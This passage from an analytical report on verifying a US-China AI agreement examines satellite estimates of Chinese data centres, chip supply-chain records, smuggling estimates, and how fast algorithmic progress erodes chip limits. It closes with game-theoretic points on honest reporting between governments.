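The Huawei campus at Horinger is the most detailed public test of these methods in China. Cottier and Bye found three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded it probably did not contain powerful AI chips. In the other zones, four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of the four showed signs of operation.

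Epoch filled gaps in the pictures with official information. It had no permit with an opening date for the fourth building, but according to a local government notice, the project completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch allowed three more months to install servers. It also assumed that about 76 percent of the rack space was in use, based on a reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area. That assumption reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217, close to Epoch's projection for the four buildings.

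The resulting estimate for the three running buildings is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales and the buildings' opening dates. If an agreement capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, no one could tell from this evidence whether Horinger complied.

Methods developed mainly on American sites may also need adjustment. In China, buildings often cover the substations, though cables remain visible. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, describe Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab with no central chiller plant, a design they say is common in the region. The buildings must still release heat, but an analyst who looked mainly for chillers could underestimate the site. Its owner, Envision, also builds wind farms and a dedicated power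 line to supply it, so ordinary grid records might not capture all its electricity use.

Chinese announcements about Galaxy raise the same difficulty as those about Ajman. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) described the campus as completed and in operation in August, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. When Tan and colleagues visited in September, only the first phase of 120 megawatts was finished, and they put the planned IT capacity at up to 800 megawatts. Part of the difference might come from counting other equipment or later phases, but the two governments would have to agree on one definition before either could call a figure false.

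Official totals are even harder to compare with photographs. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, but chips do more calculations per second with less precise numbers, so the number of chips this total implies depends on the precision used. It would equal about 183,000 H100-equivalents at the 8-bit precision Epoch uses, and about twice that at 16 bits. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a Chinese national target measured at 32 bits. A regional total also can't be used to check an individual site.

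Public data still covers few Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's data were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where countries are building. Hanso counts 633 large and very large data centers in China in 2023, along with 60 centers for AI computing, so there are many sites to check. Tan and colleagues say SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities in a commercial database. If that coverage is reliable, a government that buys the data or does similar work could know much more than the public record suggests.

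Plans can stay private until building starts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly plans to build a data center of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes the report to people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

Many American local governments put permits online, so Washington can read the same documents that Chinese analysts use to study American sites. American analysts studying China rely more on inference, and Beijing may not know how they fill the gaps. Even when both governments have the same photographs, China could therefore find it harder than the United States does to predict how its sites look to the other side.

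## Do both sides reach the same count of AI chips?

Counting AI chips directly would avoid the guesswork of estimating a site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. A chip count also seems a natural basis for an agreement, because a few companies make nearly all these chips and keep records of what they produce and sell. But the two governments cannot read all the same records, and smugglers try to keep chips out of those records.

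### From factory to data center

A company such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China designs the chip, and a factory makes the processor. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Intel in the United States and SMIC in China also make chips. A packaging plant, usually TSMC's, joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro Computer build the chips into servers, which reach a data center directly or through distributors.

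| Step | Who has the records | Who can get them more easily |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Huawei | Washington for Nvidia, Beijing for Huawei |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Intel, SMIC | Washington for TSMC and Intel, Beijing for SMIC |
| Memory and packaging | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron, TSMC | Washington |
| Servers | Dell, Super Micro | Washington |
| Export | Sellers, licensing offices, customs | Washington for its own licenses, both for lawful sales to China |
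| Installation | Data center owner, sometimes the chip's maker | Government of the host country |

The last column is an inference from where the companies are headquartered and who regulates them. Washington's power over Nvidia is the easiest to document. At a hearing on December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on chip smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Beijing presumably has at least as much power over Huawei and SMIC, but it cannot make Nvidia hand over a customer list.

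Records become less reliable after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a broker known as William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require Nvidia staff to inspect the installation. Epoch lists it as an alleged case of smuggling, so the inspection requirement apparently did not stop it.

### Why total output is fairly well known

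Each stage of production limits the next. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. If a chip needs eight stacks of memory and the three suppliers sold 8 million suitable stacks, chipmakers could have built at most 1 million chips with them, even if they announced more.

Factory capacity is also a better guide to chip output than data center capacity is to power use. According to the Institute for Progress, TSMC and the main memory suppliers have far more orders than they can fill in 2026, and some customers are offering twice the usual price. When factories run at full capacity, an analyst who knows that capacity knows roughly how much they make.

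A state would struggle to add to this output in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a factory that can make them is too large and complex to build secretly. They expect this to remain true for some years.

China's own production is harder for outsiders to check. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that one company, probably Huawei, makes 750,000 of the newest AI chips a year. Beijing could check such a figure against the company's records, while Washington would have to estimate it from outside.

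A counting error of a given size would affect China's total much more than the world's. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them to China. An error of 500,000 chips would change the world total by about 2.5 percent and China's by about 45 percent.

### Who has the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include the 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million held by a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even a tenth of the 3.36 million would fill 33 sites of 10,000 chips each, roughly the size at which satellite searches start to become unreliable.

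An owner's name does not reveal where the chips are or who is using them. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow this, with some restrictions. If a Chinese company trained a model on chips rented in Malaysia, a count of chips in China would not include them. The two governments would have to agree on whether to count chips by location, owner or user.

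Public estimates disagree about China's share. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The sum of 18.9 million is close to Epoch's world total, but the figure for China is four times Epoch's. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, since a count that includes older or weaker chips would be larger. Two governments could therefore agree closely on how many chips exist worldwide and still disagree about whether China had exceeded a limit.

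### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing capacity. The smuggling broke American export law, not an agreement between the two countries, so the estimate is better evidence of how hard chips are to count than of how China would behave under an agreement.

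Epoch estimated chip smuggling in two ways. Smuggled chips have to leave the legal supply chain, and most then pass through a seller in China, so analysts can try to measure the trade at either point.

The diversion method starts with alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 89 percent of that. In one, American prosecutors accused Super Micro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly lists only $510 million worth as going to China, although prosecutors also alleged that most of the servers went there.

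In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing processors, roughly 50,000, may be in China, but Epoch's model allows for none of them having reached it.

Epoch then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, with a median of 25 percent. Nobody can observe the detection rate directly, so Epoch bases this assumption partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 percent as at 80 percent.

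The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. It then raised the total to include chips that buyers arrange to import themselves.

| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
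| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two results are close, but they share several cases as evidence. Epoch combined them by averaging simulated results, which narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two methods make independent errors.

Two other estimates are similar, though Epoch does not treat them as separate confirmation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and its model strongly influenced Epoch's resale method. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and arrived at a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

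### Which evidence can both governments see?

Much of the evidence about smuggling is public. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100 chips, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI, reselling the chips is legal in China, which helps explain why sellers advertise openly. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found restricted chips by searching more than 100,000 public procurement documents.

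Trade records can miss nearly all of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the amount in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low, because it had only six months of government records and could count only chips named in the documents.

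American officials also have evidence that Beijing cannot see. They have secretly placed location trackers in some server shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Now that the practice is public, a smuggler knows that any shipment might contain a tracker but doesn't know which ones do. In the Super Micro case, the US Commerce Department stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Until then, the company could see that its deliveries had stopped, but Beijing could not read the allegations.

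Beijing may not know the true number of smuggled chips either. Unlike Washington, it could order sellers and buyers to report what they have, but dozens of small sellers have little reason to disclose it. A Chinese official who wanted to predict Washington's estimate would have to guess both how many chips had arrived and how many of them American investigators had found.

Two governments could read the same public estimate and disagree about whether China had broken a limit on AI chips. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total to between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. Under a cap of 2 million, one government could reasonably conclude that China had complied and the other that it had not.

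### How much could a state hide on purpose?

Smugglers have mostly worked for profit. A government preparing to break an agreement could plan ahead and might hide its chips more carefully. A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (80 percent confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the scenario's policies competently.

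*Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the figure is so low. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The essay puts the traceable share at 98.5 percent. Epoch, working from outside, traced 78 percent to an owner, so the higher estimate probably depends heavily on access to company records.

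The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips were 3 percent of the total. Hiding 0.1 to 1.4 percent of them would mean hiding roughly 22,000 to 310,000. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million by the start of 2029, and the same percentages of that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

Epoch's 3 percent figure for smuggling is more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures measure different things, because smugglers had several years and much of what they took has left evidence. Still, the comparison shows how much the lower estimate depends on better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

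The word "unambiguous" also matters for almost-public monitoring, because China might divert more than 1.4 percent and leave only ambiguous traces, such as a gap in an inventory. American analysts might then suspect a violation while Beijing believed they had noticed nothing. The estimate covers only Chinese diversion, and Beijing might find a similar American effort harder to detect because many of the records it would need belong to American companies.

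### Two years of argument over the same trade

Nvidia and its critics in Washington have disagreed about chip smuggling for years, even though they could read the same reports. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times described dozens of sellers of restricted chips in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of diversion. In March 2026, after prosecutors brought charges in the Super Micro case, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks wrote that available reporting had contradicted him (Tom's Hardware, *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). They asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether his remarks had influenced its decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

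Huang changed his position at the hearing on December 3. He told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. The acknowledgment came more than two years after the newspaper investigations.

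The two sides still disagreed about who was responsible. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a global supply chain with many tiers, Cirrone (2026) reported in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*. Warren accused him of lying repeatedly. In *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, Gioino (2026) summarized Huang's defense as a claim that Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator was demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company. The argument was now about who had seen which evidence and when, rather than whether smuggling took place.

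The dispute is an imperfect model for relations between governments. Nvidia wanted licenses to sell to China and faced legal risks if it admitted too much, so Huang's denials may not have reflected what the company believed. A government accused of cheating would have similar reasons to deny it. The denial would not harm almost-public monitoring if each side still knew what the other had seen. But an outsider could not easily tell whether the government was denying what it knew or had seen different evidence.

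### The common part of the count

Both governments can estimate the world's output of advanced AI chips from the same few production bottlenecks, so they should reach similar totals. They should also agree fairly closely on lawful sales to China, which leave records in both countries. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers lawfully imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before Washington restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, in April 2025. Even for lawful sales, the two counts could differ if one side counts chips when they are made and the other when they are delivered. IFP mentions 250,000 H200 chips that Nvidia had made for China, but these may not have reached Chinese customers.

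The private part of the count includes detailed output figures for Huawei and SMIC, any chips whose owners only one government can identify, and whatever smugglers or a covert project have diverted. This part is small compared with the world total but large compared with China's holdings. Almost-public monitoring would therefore suit a limit on new production better than a cap on each country's stock. This is an inference from the theory and the structure of the industry.

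Tracking new chips could also keep the number of hidden chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would shrink as a share of the world total as production continued, but they could still become more dangerous if a covert project found ways to get more from the same hardware.

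## Why does algorithmic progress stay private?

A limit on chips stays meaningful only while a given number of chips can do about the same work, but researchers keep finding methods that get more capability out of the same hardware. A new method needs no building permit or export license, so a rival may learn of it only when a model that uses it appears, if at all.

### What an algorithmic advance is

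The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less computing, in training or in use. Researchers measure an advance by how much computing it saves. If the old method needs an amount of computing C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. With a gain of 3, a training run that occupied 30,000 H100s needs 10,000 for the same length of time.

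An algorithmic advance may be a new network design, a better training schedule, a faster way to do the same arithmetic, or a better way to choose data. The best-known example is the Transformer, a 2017 design that replaced the older LSTM and underlies most current language models. A short paper was enough to describe it, and a researcher who changes jobs can take such an idea along without copying a file.

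Better data may matter more than better methods. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment that trained small models with combinations of public methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, while the newest methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Filtering text leaves as little physical trace as rewriting code, but buying data leaves payment records. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs.

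### How much computing does research take?

Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a rival might notice a large enough test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the hardware used in the original experiments for 36 innovations behind two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations could have been developed on eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Each of the original Transformer models was trained on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computing because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only a brief test, though sometimes on many chips at once.

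These figures come from published papers, so they omit failed experiments, many later tests at larger scale and anything that companies such as OpenAI have kept to themselves. The requirements are also rising. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. But Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most valuable advances deliver their full benefit only in large training runs. When they trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they projected their results to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between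 model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The smaller changes they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

A laboratory that can run only small tests might overlook the most important ideas, because some methods may help far more at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines a method that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations but multiplies it by 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a separate literature review, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and validate. The main weakness of the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is that their experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolate the results across about five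 orders of magnitude.

The two findings are compatible. Eight old chips were enough to invent the Transformer and show that it worked, but researchers needed much larger runs to learn how far its advantage would grow. A rival looking for secret research is therefore more likely to notice these later runs than the first experiments.

Even the later tests may be hard to see. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ operations, excluding innovations that need almost no computation. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed could do that in about a month. Analysts already struggle to find sites of that size from outside.

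The largest training runs had probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Testing an idea at that scale would take about 100,000 H100s for a month, and satellites can find a site that large. But a state could run the test in a data center that the agreement allows, where a rival could not tell it from ordinary use.

### Which signals could reveal hidden research?

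Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on the research itself. He calls clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that would reliably find them all. Of the 28 verification mechanisms he lists, eight concern covert projects, and most of those depend on people or records rather than sensors.

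The table combines the main ones with signals that exist without any agreement. Its last column is an inference from the theory of almost-public monitoring.

| Signal | What it might reveal | Does the observed state know what its rival learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Methods that researchers chose to share | Yes |
| Hiring | A growing team or a new line of work | Partly |
| Whistleblowers | A secret project and its purpose | Usually not |
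| Intercepted messages, informants, financial records | Plans, chip rentals, recruitment | Usually not |
| Interviews with researchers | Past work, if the answers are honest | Mostly, if its own officials attend |
| Short-notice inspections | Notes, code and chips at one site | Mostly, if it knows what the inspectors found |

Publications come closest to a public signal and can reveal a great deal. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train a Chinese one. But they had no reason to hide this, since the practice was legal. Once an agreement banned a line of research, the people most likely to keep publishing would be those breaking the rules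 openly. Scher thinks monitoring open sources could catch them, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of nuclear work.

Hiring might give away a larger project. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. But a government might not need to recruit anyone if it could give secret work to people already employed at a permitted laboratory. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy, and a project that relies on them would not cause well-known scientists to disappear from public life.

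Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to detect covert projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to the informant's family might also help. These incentives would improve detection, but the tips would still be private signals.

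Secret intelligence has the same drawback, and AI research leaves less evidence to find than a weapons program does. Scher notes that data centers and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Financial records might show a large rental or a series of unusual salaries.

Interviews and inspections could produce evidence that both sides see. In Scher's proposal, a researcher's own government might oversee the interview, and an international judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve each search. He suggests these arrangements to prevent abuse, but they would also help the observed state know what the inspectors had learned. But it would be hard to decide whom to interview and where to search. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection of any facility at short notice,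 and none has ever used it. Lie detectors would not settle doubtful cases either, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

### DeepSeek's model and its competing explanations

Once a developer releases a model, both governments can test it. They still may not agree on how the developer made it so capable.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering. On some tests it came close to o1, which OpenAI had introduced months earlier. The release shook the stock market. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which R1 was built on, took 2.8 million chip-hours. A comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on better chips.

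Observers explained DeepSeek's result in several ways. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* credits better design and training, but notes that some people doubted the reported numbers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes R1 as the work of a lab that switched to reasoning models unusually quickly. Epoch AI suggests that the result was less surprising than it looked, because methods everywhere were improving several-fold a year and DeepSeek may also have trained on a stronger model's outputs.

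Under a limit on chips, a model might perform as though its developer had used ten times the computing power it declared. The developer might have found better methods, which the limit would allow, or it might have hidden chips. Scher lists tests for unexplained gains in capability among his mechanisms for known laboratories. Such a test could alert both governments to the same anomaly, but they could not tell from it which explanation was right. The developer's government might know that the cause was better methods and be surprised when its rival treated the gain as a violation.

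### The dispute over distillation

By 2026 Washington and Beijing were arguing about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

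Published evidence supports a position between the two. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI concludes from this and other cases that distillation can probably reduce the computing needed several-fold, but not enough to close the tenfold gap between some Chinese companies and the American leaders. It also notes that strong reasoning models typically need large-scale training by trial and error, which distillation does not replace.

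Distillation may also matter more for some models than for others. Interconnects argues that it contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that ranked third on one broad capability index. If so, a government that attributed all Chinese progress to distillation would underestimate China's own research.

Even when anyone can download a model, the American and Chinese governments have partly private views of where its abilities came from, because each country holds different evidence that could help show this. American companies can see which accounts sent suspicious numbers of queries, but not what happened to the answers. Chinese developers know what they trained on, but may not know which of their queries the American companies noticed.

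### What laboratories have not released

Released models also give an outdated picture. The evaluation group METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to Globaia's summary of METR's later assessment of Anthropic (November 5, 2026), METR's estimate of the company's progress was higher than the published estimate, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

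This makes measured gaps hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at about three months. Many of the downloadable models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so these figures roughly indicate how far China trails the United States. But they compare only models that the public can use. The real gap is larger if American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if the reverse is true. Neither government can easily check how much the other's companies are holding back.

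Disclosure can also give away the advance. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A state can tell its rival how many missiles it has without handing any over, but a detailed enough account of a training method may be all the rival needs to use it. Coe and Vaynman's warning that inspections can expose weaknesses therefore applies strongly to research.

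### How quickly does a chip limit go out of date?

Private advances also change what the visible evidence means. Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 10,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the smallest site that satellites find reliably would hold. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years the same model would take 10,000/3⁴, or about 123 H100-equivalents, which is too few for analysts to spot from outside.

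Newer estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. The most recent measurement, from Dwarkesh Podcast, is a factor of 1.57 a year, but it covers only small models, public methods and the first stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues put the rate at about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023 for models trained with the computing budgets of the time. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was 10 for all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher study how governments could halt AI development. The figure of 60 is a weighted average, and the median from the same data is 16.

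The table applies each rate to a model that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents at the start.

| Yearly reduction factor | H100-equivalents needed after four years | Time until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 1,646 | 5.1 years |
| 2.1 | 514 | 3.1 years |
| 3 | 123 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1 | 1 year |
| 60 | Less than 1 | 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year is the best available replacement for the threefold rate, because it is newer and covers all of training. It implies that the requirement would fall from 10,000 chips to 100 in two years. The same calculation gives a single chip after four years, which is a reason to doubt the calculation. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, progress should slow as the run shrinks.

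Some of the measured savings also come from distillation. Estimates usually leave out the computing used to train the larger teacher model. A covert project could still use existing downloadable models as teachers, but it would gain less from distillation once it had caught up with them.

There is also little data. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that comparison implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly improvement factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but described the method as quite unreliable.

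Even at the slowest rate in the table, the requirement falls to about 1,000 H100-equivalents in five years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden computing is the first control to fail as requirements fall. They argue that controls on known chips last longer because inspectors who monitor every chip at a site don't need the site to be large. Barnett adds that governments would have to keep lowering the legal limit on training runs. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could at least try to recover smuggled chips.

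The uncertainty also makes the two sides' signals agree less closely. Suppose both governments find the same undeclared site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. One thinks training a dangerous model still takes 10,000, so it regards the site as a minor breach. The other has secretly learned how to train such a model with 800, so it regards the site as an emergency. They have the same photograph and chip count, but each interprets them using private knowledge of its own methods. This example is an inference from the definition of almost-public monitoring.

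### Do limits on chips push effort into research?

A developer's capabilities depend roughly on what researchers call effective compute, which is the amount of computing it has multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A state barred from doubling its chips can get the same result by doubling its efficiency, and its rival will find that harder to see. An agreement that limits only chips and buildings therefore gives both sides a reason to move money and talent into research.

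American export controls offer a partial test, since they restrict China's access to chips but not its research. AsiaOne reports that China is using distillation partly to offset the controls, and quotes a former Alibaba engineer who said its appeal is that a developer pays for one expensive answer and then uses it repeatedly. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of computing also pushes companies to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. Barnett thinks strict caps could similarly steer research toward methods that take little computing to develop and work best in small systems. A covert project would want these methods most.

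A shortage of chips does not guarantee success, however. Epoch AI notes that companies with the most computing power, such as OpenAI and Google, produced many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. Companies with less can copy these ideas, but they still have to find out which details work. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

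These facts support the reply that a covert project would progress slowly because it would have so little computing power. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, one four-hundredth of the roughly 200 million worldwide. If better methods tripled efficiency each year, they would make up that difference in about five and a half years. At a tenfold yearly rate, they would take about two years and seven months. Those rates come from a period when many companies were experimenting on a large scale and learning from each other. A small project working alone should be slower, especially if the most valuable ideas need large tests.

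How much slower depends on how many ideas reach the project from permitted laboratories, and on how much a shortage of chips holds back research once AI systems do most of it. Outsiders can't observe either well. The scenario tries to limit the flow of ideas by having permitted developers improve their models mainly with more computing instead of better methods. Scher says that the strength of the chip bottleneck is not publicly established.

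If a long pause stopped permitted laboratories from advancing, a rival that improved at a fraction of the normal rate could eventually overtake them. A ban on the research itself might delay this. Scher informally estimates that making the work illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on credible enforcement, which would be hardest to achieve against a government that sponsored the research in secret.

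## Can talk and shared data make signals more alike?

Much of the evidence about a rival's chips and research reaches only one government, but governments can tell each other what they have seen. Even if the evidence is secret, an announcement about it is public, so both sides can base their next move on it. Economists call an announcement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk makes the two sides' signals more alike only if both have a reason to be honest.

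### Why honesty can be costly

*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) studies cartels whose members may secretly cut prices. A firm with low sales may suspect a price cut while the others see nothing wrong. The paper shows that the firms can sustain collusion if they voluntarily announce what they observe.

But an honest announcement may hurt the player who makes it. Suppose the two states follow grim trigger, each has its own secret report with independent errors, and A's report is bad. If A announces this, both states will defect forever, whereas cooperation continues if A says "good". As in the earlier case of punishing alone, A does better to ignore the bad report, and B can then cheat safely. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) makes the general point that players are reluctant to trigger a sanction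 that penalizes them too.

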